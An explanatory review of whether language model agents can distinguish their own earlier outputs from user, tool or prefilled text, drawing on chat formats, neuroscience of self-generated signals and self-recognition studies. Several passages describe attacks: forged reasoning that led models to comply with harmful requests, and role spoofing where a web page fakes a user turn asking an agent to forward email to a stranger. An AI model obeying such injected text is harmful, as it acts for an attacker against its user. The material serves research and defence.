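# Whether language model agents can tell their own earlier outputs from external input

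## What can a model go on to tell its own words from others'?

A large language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens, which are mostly words and parts of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. A separate step picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the sequence. The network then runs again on the longer sequence, and repeating this process produces a reply one token at a time. Developers turn a model into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a web browser or an email account, whose results go into the same sequence. After an hour of work, that sequence may contain the developer's instructions, a few requests from the user, many pages that the model wrote and even more that strangers wrote.

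Source attribution means saying where a passage in the sequence came from: the model itself, the user, a tool or someone else. An agent that mistakes a sentence on a web page for its user's request may carry it out, and an agent that mistakes its own guess for something it looked up has no reason to check it. Attribution also matters in safety research, where many tests put invented words into a model's past turns to see how it continues. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests can mislead if the model recognises that the words aren't its own and acts on that.

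### One exchange as a single sequence

Suppose a user asks an agent when the city museum closes on Sundays. The model reasons briefly, calls a tool that fetches the museum's web page, reads the page and answers. We can follow this exchange almost token by token in the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

The sequence opens with a system message, which gives the model's identity, the date and the amount of reasoning wanted, and a developer message, which gives instructions and a list of tools. The user's message comes next, made up of a start marker, the word "user", a marker that closes the header, the question and an end marker. The software adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It writes its reasoning in a channel named "analysis" ("Need the opening hours, fetch the page"), then a message addressed to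 the tool, then a marker that signals a call and halts generation. The software fetches the page, inserts its text as a new message with the tool's name in the header, opens another assistant message and runs the model over the whole sequence again. The model then writes, in a channel named "final", that the museum closes at five.

A model's context is all the text it reads before it produces its next token. A passage's role is its labelled source, which can be system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. OpenAI's format adds a developer role and files reasoning under the assistant. The role tag is the marker that states the role. Roles also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant and tool.

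The start and end markers are special tokens, reserved entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text cannot produce. If someone types the characters of a start marker into a web page, the software turns them into several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, 2026).

The harness is the software around the model that assembles the context, runs the tools and stores the history. A conversation does not change the network's weights, so the model has to receive the history again with every request. In the sample code in OpenAI's *Conversation state*, the developer's program keeps a list, appends the model's output and the next user message, and sends the list again. The harness therefore holds the record of what the model wrote, and even a faithful harness alters it slightly. For example, OpenAI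 tells developers to replace the marker that ends a gpt-oss answer with the ordinary end marker before they store the message.

A harness can also add words through prefill, which is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn as if the model had written it. For older Claude models, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended that developers write the opening words of a response and let the model continue, as a way to skip preambles or enforce a format. Software can also add prefill routinely. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the software for Qwen-3, a Chinese open-weight model, switches reasoning off by writing an empty block of reasoning at the start of the assistant's turn. In experiments, Wang and colleagues insert text in the reasoning, in roughly the first 25 words of the answer, and as a whole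 earlier assistant turn.

### Why no token carries a trace of its author

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position in the sequence, a transformer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, from the token at that position and the tokens before it. A separate step outside the network then chooses the next token. The network receives the identity of the chosen token but no information about how it was chosen.

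If a model samples the words "The museum closes at five" in one run, and a developer types them at the same place after the same context in another, the network receives the same inputs at every position. It applies the same function to them, so it arrives at the same states, including the state from which it predicts what follows "five". Nothing intrinsic marks the words as self-produced. This conclusion follows from the architecture rather than from experiment, and it holds for any model whose only input is tokens in order, though not for designs that attach a source label to each token.

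On real hardware the two runs can differ in the last digits, because computers round and the order of additions affects the rounding. These small differences can change a model's reply. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of additions constant, all 1,000 replies were identical.

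With standard software, that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling, and it can differ between text read in one block and text generated token by token. A sampled passage may therefore produce very slightly different numbers than the same passage typed in. But the difference varies with server traffic and disappears once the harness sends the history back and the server processes it all again, so it is hard to see how a model could learn to rely on it.

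A model that treats its own outputs and external text alike can become wrongly confident. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, shows this with a small example. One of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random, treats its pick as the expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

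The same thing can happen with words. Let θ stand for something that the writers of the training text knew and the model does not, such as what is on a menu. Let x₁ and x₃ be words from outside and x₂ a word that the model produced. Ordinary prediction updates its estimate of θ on all three:

P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₂ | θ, x₁) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

But the model chose x₂ in ignorance of θ, so x₂ is no evidence about it. The correct update treats x₂ as an intervention, written do(x₂), and leaves its factor out:

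P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the error with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when asked again. In training text, a sentence about the menu would usually come from someone who had seen it.

The derivation applies to a pure predictor that doesn't distinguish its own words from other people's. Ortega and colleagues add that the damage is negligible when the observations alone are enough to settle the question, and that suitable training can teach a model to treat its own tokens differently from others. Such a model still needs some way to tell which tokens are its own.

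### The evidence that remains

Role tags are the most dependable evidence about labels. Edelman and colleagues give a rule that always recovers the labelled role: go back to the most recent special token and read the role word after it. A two-layer transformer could do this. However, the rule shows who wrote the text only if the harness labels it accurately, and a prefill sits under the assistant's tag even though the model didn't write it.

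A model can also use content and style. Users tend to write short requests, tools often return structured data, and reasoning has its own typical phrases, such as "The user wants...". In ordinary training data, a message's style nearly always matches its tag. Edelman and colleagues therefore argue that a model can do almost perfectly in training by relying on style and neglecting the tag. Relying on style fails when someone writes in a style that doesn't match their role.

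The model can also judge by how closely a passage matches what it would have written itself. A token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of about 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of about 4.6. Entropy is the average surprise of the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it measures the model's uncertainty. When a model samples from its own probabilities, surprise equals entropy on average, as G. and Lindsey note in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). A long stretch of text in which surprise is well above entropy therefore probably came from someone else.

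None of this requires the model to remember writing anything, because it recomputes its predictions from the context each time, for sampled and inserted text alike. But a close match between a text and those predictions is only evidence that the model wrote it, not proof. A famous quotation or a routine line of code is highly probable whoever wrote it, and a harness that samples only the most likely tokens will make the model's own text less surprising than the entropy of its predictions would suggest.

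Researchers call text on-policy if the model itself generated it in the present setting, and off-policy otherwise. For example, G. and Lindsey asked a model to describe haggis, then placed the opening words of its answer, "Haggis is", at the start of its answer to a different request, "Think of a food". Those words were off-policy there because the model had not produced them in reply to that request. G. and Lindsey also found that instruction-tuned models tend to settle on a topic before the first word of such an answer, so fit can mean agreement with a plan as well as with word-by-word probabilities.

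Whether a model learns to use any of this depends on its training. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict existing text, it never receives its own outputs as input. G. and Lindsey observe that it therefore has no incentive to recognise them. Later training on the assistant's replies could create that incentive.

Many harnesses also discard part of the evidence. OpenAI instructs developers who use gpt-oss to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep it while a tool call is under way. vLLM's *harmony utils*, part of a widely used program for running models, does this automatically. In the museum exchange, the model's reasoning is still in its context when the web page arrives. If the user then asks about Mondays, the reasoning is gone but the answer "five" remains. The tokens before that answer have changed since the model wrote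 it, so the internal states differ too. Little is lost with a short answer, but without the reasoning, the model may assign a low probability to the result of a long calculation, even though it produced that result itself.

How much earlier reasoning a model keeps varies by company and model generation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes discarding the reasoning of GPT-5.5-era models between steps of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus models from 4.5 on and Sonnet models from 4.6 on keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older ones keep only the reasoning from the current turn.

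### Three abilities and the errors they allow

Knowing "who said what" covers three abilities. One is reading the labelled role, for which the tags give the right answer. Another is recognising authorship, where the right answer depends on who actually produced the tokens. The last is giving a passage the authority that its source deserves, and here the standard is a rule about whom to obey. Ordinary use pulls them apart:

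| Passage | Labelled role | Author | Authority it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question about closing time | User | The user | A request to carry out |
| The museum's web page | Tool | A stranger | Information only |
| "The museum closes at", a developer's prefill | Assistant | The developer | That of the developer |
| Notes the model saved yesterday and reopens with a file tool | Tool | The model | Information only |
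| The model's earlier answer, pasted in by the user | User | The model | Whatever the user asks to have done with it |

A turn tagged as the assistant's may have been written by a different model. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* allows for conversations in which a router hands a turn to another model, including one from another provider. Anthropic's servers check that reasoning sent back to its newer models came from Claude and that nothing before it has changed, but this check happens outside the model. Anthropic's API also rejects a prefilled final turn for Claude 4.6 and later models.

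Wang and colleagues define the capability they study as distinguishing assistant-side text that someone supplied or modified from text that the current model produced in the current interaction. They score separately whether the model moves away from the inserted text. A model may reject an inserted opinion because it disagrees with it, without recognizing that it did not write the words.

Three kinds of misattribution matter most for agents. In the first, a model mistakes its own text for the user's. For example, a model might end its answer by offering to book two tickets. The user replies with a question about parking, and the model books the tickets as if the user had ordered them.

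A model can mistake outside text for its own. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrote passages that imitated a model's reasoning and added them to harmful requests. One passage, for example, concluded that the request was allowed because the user was wearing a green shirt. Models often complied, and Ye and colleagues infer that the models mistook the forged reasoning for their own.

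A model can also mistake a tool's text for the user's. For example, a museum's web page returned by a tool might contain a fake start marker, the word "user" and a request to forward the latest email to a stranger. Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing. It is a form of prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source gets a model to follow an attacker's instruction.

A model that follows an injected instruction may have mistaken its source, or it may have correctly identified the words as coming from a web page and followed them anyway. Ye and colleagues raise this problem about earlier experiments that moved instructions from one role to another and often found the output unchanged. The model might have misread the role, or read it correctly and ignored how the roles are ranked. Resistance is also ambiguous, since a model can refuse to send a file of passwords because the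 request resembles attacks from its training, whoever seems to be asking. Edelman and colleagues reduce this second ambiguity with a control in which the user openly makes the same request, and they measure how often the model agrees. This keeps them from treating a refusal as evidence that the model can tell sources apart when it would refuse the request from anyone.

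## How do brains tell self-produced signals from outside ones?

Animals have a problem with their own signals much like the one a language model has with its own text. When a fish emits an electric pulse or a person speaks, the sense organs respond much as they would to a pulse or a voice from somewhere else. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, note that sensory receptors cannot separate the two, so the central nervous system has to. Brains can use the command that produces a signal to mark it as their own at that moment. They can also judge a signal or a memory afterwards by its qualities.

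### Marking a signal at production

A blowfly turns to follow its surroundings when they rotate, a reflex that keeps its view steady. When the fly itself turns, the surroundings sweep across its eyes in the same way, but the reflex does not pull it back. In 1950, to find out why, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction of the visual motion. As soon as the fly started to move in either direction, it circled continuously. The brain was therefore not simply switching the reflex off during voluntary movement, because then the direction of the visual motion would not have mattered.

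They proposed that the fly's visual centre receives an efference copy, an internal copy of the motor command, which serves to predict and subtract the visual motion that the movement will cause. In simplified form, let r be the motion that the fly causes, e the motion with an outside cause, and p the prediction. The eyes deliver r + e, and the fly reacts to what remains after the subtraction:

(r + e) − p

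If the prediction is accurate, p equals r, and subtracting it leaves only e. In the fly with the reversed head, the eyes signal −r + e, so the subtraction leaves e − 2r. The copy doubles the apparent motion instead of cancelling it, and the fly keeps turning to correct for it.

Roger Sperry, working independently in the United States, saw the same circling in a swellfish after he rotated one of its eyes and covered the other. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the midbrain that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry called the internal signal a corollary discharge. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, but his is broader and covers any signal from the motor system that changes how the brain processes sensation, including signals that strengthen a response.

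Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, describe how the brain is thought to recognize its own sound when a person says "ah". Motor areas send a command to the mouth, tongue and larynx, and a transformed version of it to sensory areas. There it produces a prediction of the sound, which the brain compares with the sound that arrives. If they match, the auditory response shrinks and the brain tags the sound as its own. If they don't, the response stays strong and the brain processes the difference further. Researchers still debate the exact circuit, and the location of the comparison is speculative.

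In the usual test, participants repeat a syllable while researchers record their brain activity. For comparison, the researchers distort the voice in real time or play back a faithful recording several minutes later. Auditory cortex responds less to the undistorted voice during speech than to the distorted voice or the recording. The stronger response to the distorted voice shows that the brain predicts what the voice should sound like, rather than only dampening hearing during speech.

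When the brain responds less to a signal during movement, the cause could be a copy of the motor command or feedback from the muscles, joints and skin. Experiments on bats in the 1970s could not separate these two explanations. They found that a pathway in the bat's brain responded less to the bat's own call than to an equally loud recording, although the auditory nerve responded equally to both. To separate the explanations, researchers have to block the movement and keep the command.

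African mormyrid fish are well suited to studying this question. They emit brief electric pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects, and each motor command produces exactly one pulse. A paralysing drug blocks the pulse, but an electrode near the tail still picks up the commands. Bennett and Steinbach delivered artificial pulses to paralysed fish at various delays after each command. A midbrain area that processes signals from other fish did not respond to artificial pulses that arrived within a narrow window just after the command. The fish had neither moved nor emitted anything, so the cause of the missing response had to be internal.

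In the pathway that senses objects through distortions of the fish's own electric field, the same command strengthens responses to pulses that arrive 6 to 11 milliseconds later. In the pathway that detects the weak fields of prey, receptors keep responding to the fish's own pulse for about 100 milliseconds. Blocking all input for that long would hide the prey, so the brain learns to subtract the response to the fish's own pulse. Bell paired an artificial pulse with each command for several minutes, and the neurons' response to it fell sharply. When Bell removed the pulse, the neurons responded to the command alone, in a pattern close to the inverse of their original response to the pulse. This "negative image" faded as further commands came without a pulse.

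A cricket's song exceeds 100 decibels at close range. Poulet and Hedwig traced the signal that inhibits the cricket's auditory neurons during singing to an identified nerve cell. After they cut the nerves that could carry feedback from the wings, the auditory neurons were still inhibited in time with the now silent song. Activating the cell suppressed the auditory neurons, and inactivating it removed the suppression during singing.

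In people, the effect influences how hard they push. In *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003), six pairs of participants took turns pressing on each other's left index finger. A motor started each exchange with a force of 0.25 newtons. Each participant was told to return the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, which compounds to about thirteen times the starting force over eight turns.

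A second test, with 12 people working alone, suggests why. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the participant tried to reproduce it. Participants consistently pushed too hard when they pressed with their right index finger through a sensor resting on the left one. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled the motor. Shergill and colleagues fitted a straight line to the reproduced forces in each condition, and the line for direct pressing had an intercept 0.53 newtons higher and a slope 49% steeper than the line for the joystick. The participants knew they were causing the force in both conditions, but the joystick lacked the familiar relation between a movement and the touch that follows, so the brain had no good prediction to apply.

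Researchers disagree about which calculation produces the effect. In *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, a simulated participant pushes too hard because it has less confidence in sensations that it causes itself, without subtracting a predicted sensation from the actual one. In *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability*, the brain divides the sensation by a noisy prediction. This model implies that self-produced touch should feel more variable from trial to trial, which matches the data.

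### Judging the source afterwards

An efference copy acts around the moment of the command, so it is little help to someone who wonders in the evening whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring in 1981 to describe this kind of judgment, where a person decides whether a memory came from perception or from their own mind. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out a more general framework that also covers deciding between two outside sources, such as a tabloid and a news magazine.

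According to the framework, a memory usually carries no label of its source, so people infer the source from the memory's features. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Source Monitoring*, write that memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental work that went into them, such as deliberately forming an image. The two kinds overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People usually judge quickly, but when a mistake would matter they may look for further evidence. For example, they may realize that a clear memory of talking to a friend at a party must be wrong because the friend was abroad that week.

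Correct and mistaken attributions come from the same process, which makes the errors fairly predictable. Errors are more common when sources are similar. Henkel and Franklin's *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* reports three studies in which people were more likely to say they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled one they had seen. The error rate rose with the number of lookalikes. People can also attribute features from one sense to another. *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events* (Henkel, Franklin and Johnson, 2000) reports more false memories of seeing an event among people who had both imagined seeing it and actually heard it than among people who had done only one of these. Errors fell when participants evaluated their memories more carefully.

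Weak evidence about an item's source also causes errors. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) found in *Monitoring what is real* that people were less accurate about the source of items they had heard than of items they had seen, and less accurate after thinking than after speaking aloud.

People also mistake their own inferences for things they were told. Johnson's *Reality Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people heard that a spy threw a secret document into the fireplace. Many later claimed to have heard that the spy burned it, although the story never mentioned a lit fire.

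Brain imaging links these judgments to the prefrontal cortex. In *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, Turner, Simons and colleagues (2008) asked people whether they had perceived or imagined an item, and in which of two lists it had appeared. Outer parts of the frontmost prefrontal region were active for both questions, while parts near the midline were involved in telling perceived items from imagined ones. In *Beta-band activity in medial prefrontal cortex predicts source memory encoding and retrieval*, 15 people read sentences and supplied the last word of half of them. Prefrontal activity near the midline predicted how accurately they could later say which words were their own.

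Brain activity can also follow what a person believes about the source, whether or not the belief is true, as Kensinger and Schacter's *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality-monitoring Task* found in a study of 16 people. Patients with frontal damage sometimes confabulate, giving false accounts they believe, and some are unaware that anything is wrong. Simons, Garrison and Johnson reviewed the evidence on healthy people and patients in 2017. *Sorting Out What is Real* (2017), the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's interview with Simons about the review, also reports Johnson's observation that reality monitoring improves through childhood as frontal functions develop.

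The same problem arises even when there is no delay, because imagining something reactivates much of the system for perceiving it. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that this reuse is efficient because a separate system for imagination would need its own copy of everything the brain has learned about how the world behaves.

*Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) tested whether the brain discounts a sensation because the person meant to imagine it. In the online experiment, 272 people imagined a tilted pattern of stripes while watching flickering noise. On the last trial, without warning, a faint real pattern appeared, either at the imagined tilt or perpendicular to it. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that real patterns may appear start looking for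 them.

The matching pattern seemed real to 41% of people, compared with 25% for the perpendicular one. If the brain discounted what people intended to imagine, the matching pattern should have seemed real less often. People who judged the matching pattern real also rated their imagery as more vivid than those who didn't, at 3.12 on average against 2.16. In a second experiment, 339 people saw no real pattern, and vividness ratings were again higher among those who thought they had seen one. Dijkstra and Fleming conclude that imagined and perceived signals add up, and that people judge what they experience to be real if the sum crosses a threshold.

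A later brain-imaging study led by Dijkstra, *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), found a combined signal of this kind in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples. The signal's strength on each trial predicted whether people would confuse imagery with perception. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, applies the threshold. They have not yet tested whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus makes things seem more real.

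People do not seem to notice when their imagery misleads them. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, imagining a pattern made participants more likely to report seeing it, but did not make them less confident in those reports. In one of the two experiments, it made them more confident.

Signal strength is probably not the only cue the brain uses to tell imagination from perception. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea point out that vivid imagination and faint perception overlap. A sense of control isn't enough on its own either, because some mental images come uninvited and people also deliberately direct their attention to real things. The three researchers expect the brain to weigh several cues according to the task. Other theorists propose a dedicated signal that separates reality from imagination. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters describe this disagreement in a conference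 abstract.

### Hallucinated voices

Feinberg suggested in 1978 that a failure of corollary discharge might explain why people with schizophrenia can lose the distinction between themselves and the world. If the copy is missing or inaccurate, the brain doesn't predict the sound of the person's own speech, just as it doesn't predict a stranger's. Whitford and Ford count more than a dozen studies in which people with schizophrenia, or young people at high risk of it, showed less suppression of the auditory response to their own voice than healthy participants. Because the effect also appears in people at risk, long illness alone is unlikely to be the cause. But researchers have found similar abnormalities in eye and finger movements, so a weak copy does not by itself explain why patients hear voices in particular.

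People often hear such voices when they are not speaking, so the theory also requires silent inner speech to produce a copy. Recent work supports this. *A Comparison of Oscillatory Characteristics in Covert Speech and Speech Perception* (Moon, Orlandi and Chau, 2022) cites experiments in which the prediction accompanying inner speech was precisely timed and specific to the imagined sound. Whitford and Ford report that inner speech reduces activity in auditory cortex much as speaking aloud does. In a 2025 study by Whitford and others, this reduction was abnormal in people with schizophrenia, especially in those who heard voices.

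On the threshold account, the error is instead in judging whether a signal is real. If imagery is too strong or the threshold is too low, a person's own thoughts would seem real. Scientific American describes a 2016 study in which healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words. Those more prone to hallucinations reported hearing a voice more often, whether or not there was one. Milder errors of this kind are common. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, note that people tested with word pairs tend to mistake words they imagined for words they perceived.

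The two accounts are hard to reconcile because inner speech appears to reduce the auditory response, while imagined stripes added to the evidence for real ones. Inner speech may behave more like a movement than picturing stripes does, but the experiments also tested different senses and measured different things. The comparisons of patients with healthy people are also correlational, so a weak copy could accompany hallucinations without causing them.

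### What each solution predicts for other systems

A tag made when a signal is produced depends on who produced the signal, not on what it resembles, so it should distinguish the signal from even a perfect imitation. The speech experiments come close to testing this. A recording of someone's own voice is a nearly perfect imitation, yet auditory cortex responds to it more strongly than it did to the same sounds during speech. Such a tag can still fail if it is linked to the wrong signal. In the paralysed fish, the link depends on timing, so an artificial pulse that arrives within the right few milliseconds is treated as the fish's own.

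A system that infers a signal's source from its features should make mistakes when someone copies those features, and more mistakes the closer the copy is, as happened with Henkel and Franklin's lookalikes. It should also mistake its own output for outside input when the usual features are missing. Careful checking will help only while some distinguishing feature remains.

These predictions suggest a test for any system. If researchers change only who produced a signal, keeping its content and context the same, a change in the system's judgment points to a tag. If they change the style but keep the producer the same, a change in judgment points to inference from features. Some systems will respond to both changes. Auditory cortex, for instance, responds more strongly to a speaker's own voice when the voice is distorted.

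An animal's efference copy comes from a motor command that exists only when the animal acts. A language model's architecture provides no such signal with the model's own tokens. The nearest equivalent is the role tag, but the harness adds it regardless of who wrote the words. A model's next-token predictions resemble the sensations an animal predicts from an efference copy, but the model makes them for everything it reads, including a stranger's web page. A close match between prediction and text is therefore only evidence from which the model could infer that it wrote the text.

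The features that people rely on also apply only partly to language models. A model receives its own words and a web page in the same form, so it has no equivalent of the difference between faint imagery and vivid perception. Its written reasoning may be the closest equivalent to the traces of mental work in a human memory, but many harnesses delete it. Unlike human memories, which fade, a model's earlier words stay unchanged in the context until the harness removes them. Ranjan and colleagues, who adapted the word-pair test for language models, point out that a model can sometimes answer by looking the word up.

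Animals also get far more practice than current AI at linking actions to their results. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts animals, which learn through a constant cycle of action and feedback, with current AI, which learns mostly from data that others have selected. Much of the biological work looks for weakened responses to self-produced signals, but a model has to read its own words closely to continue a sentence or an argument. If a network does mark text as its own, it may well do so with a stronger response, as electric fish do when they use their own pulses to sense nearby objects.

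## Can models say which words were theirs when asked?

Researchers test this in two ways. In text recognition, a model reads a passage outside the conversation that produced it and says whether it wrote the passage. This is hard because the model can judge only by style, content and how well the passage fits its own predictions. In source recall, a user and a model both supply items in one conversation, and the model later says who supplied which. The model should find this easy, since the conversation still contains the answer.

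### Recognising a text outside its conversation

The results from 2024 conflicted. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles that already had human-written summaries. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. All three models did best when the other summary came from a person, and Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were both right more than 90% of the time.

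When Panickssery and colleagues showed models one summary at a time and asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had written it, every model did worse, and only GPT-4 still did noticeably better than chance. But GPT-4 rarely answered yes, even for its own summaries, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer yes regardless of who wrote the summary.

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) based their test on security questions, such as asking a customer to name their kindergarten teacher. Ten models wrote questions meant to help them recognise their own answers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each tried to pick its own answer out of two, three or five. No model managed this consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's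 only about 30% of the time. The models largely agreed on whose answers to choose, and the pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were trying to pick the best answer, whoever wrote it.

A few questions produced accuracy above 90%. The answers to these often had a giveaway, such as a stock preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting. No more than five models scored above 70% on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

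A model that always picks the better text will seem to recognise itself against weaker models and score below chance against stronger ones. This could explain why Llama 2 failed against GPT-4 in the study by Panickssery and colleagues. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although Llama 2 was the weakest of the three. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another 2024 study, by Laine and others, had mixed results that were clearly above chance for some models.

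In 2025, new evidence seemed to count against the idea that models can recognize their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava et al., 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts. Asked to name a text's author from a list of all ten, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of their guesses on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their reasoning often linked good writing with those two families.

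The models also said whether they had written each text themselves. Nine texts in ten came from other models, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. Bai and colleagues count this as failure, but a score below 90% does not prove it. Suppose a model claims 60% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's. It clearly has some ability, yet it is right only 78% of the time:

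0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78

The F1 score is better evidence. It combines the share of a model's own texts that it claims as its own with the share of all its claims that are correct. The imagined model would score 35%, and a model that claimed every text would score 18%. All ten real models scored below 30%.

Even F1 can fail to show that a model recognizes its own text if the model rarely claims any. GPT-5, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen almost always answered "no" when asked whether they had written a text. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 explained that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". GLM, by contrast, claimed nearly half of all the texts.

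### Why the scores disagree

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of the conflict to how researchers ask the question. They tested 21 models on summaries, general conversation, safety questions and code. When a model judged one text at a time, they averaged its accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on other models' texts. A model that always says it didn't write the text therefore scores 50%, however many of the texts are its own.

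Showing a model two texts avoids habitual "no" answers, because the model has to claim one of them. It also lets the model compare styles, but it makes it easy to pick the better text instead of recognizing its own. Depending on the kind of text, the rate at which models judged their own text better explained 61% to 89% of the variation in how often they identified it as theirs. When models saw only one text, the range was 4% to 75%.

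To separate recognition from quality, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would pick out its own text when the alternative came from an equally strong model. They measured strength using Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. These are their estimates for some of the stronger models, with chance at 50%. Only Gemini reasoned before answering.

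| Model | Choosing between two texts | Judging a single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Average over all models and modes | 59.9% | 54.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to recognise its own writing when tested with pairs of texts, but not when tested with single texts. Panickssery and colleagues got their best results with pairs, while Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time.

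The estimates may still overstate recognition. Two models with equal votes on Arena can differ in quality on a particular text, and a model may like its own style more than human voters do. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for length or correctness, and they note that in earlier work Llama 3 8B recognised its own text less well when the texts were equal in length. However, brief training on one version of the test generally improved performance on other versions, so models can probably learn recognition as a fairly general skill.

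A model that correctly identifies its own text may be recognising a writing style rather than an author. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries, about 30 from each source. The model labelled summaries it had written as its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and human-written ones with a probability near zero. But the probability was about as high for summaries by its base model, the same network before its training as an assistant.

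The model also denied writing text it had written in character. When G. told it to write as a librarian and later asked about the summaries without that instruction, it claimed them with a probability of 0.89. The probability was 0.05 for summaries it had written as a pirate. G. then had the model answer in character too. As a pirate, it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with only 0.30. The same network wrote all of these summaries, so its answers seem to depend on whether the character it is playing would write that way.

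Low surprise doesn't explain the answers either. The model predicts famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence with very little uncertainty, yet it correctly denied writing them.

### Information that the answers don't use

A model that fails on single texts may lack information about their source, or it may have the information and not use it when it answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive Surgery* that models do have the information. They gave three open models, each with about 8 billion parameters, a mixture of the model's own texts and other texts, and recorded the network's final internal state for each text. They used labelled examples to find which directions in the space of internal states are typical of the model's own texts and which of other texts. For a new text, their program measures which set of directions better fits the model's internal state,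 then edits that state so that the model gives the matching answer. Average accuracy rose from 39% to 83% for a Qwen model, from 49% to 66% for a Llama model and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model.

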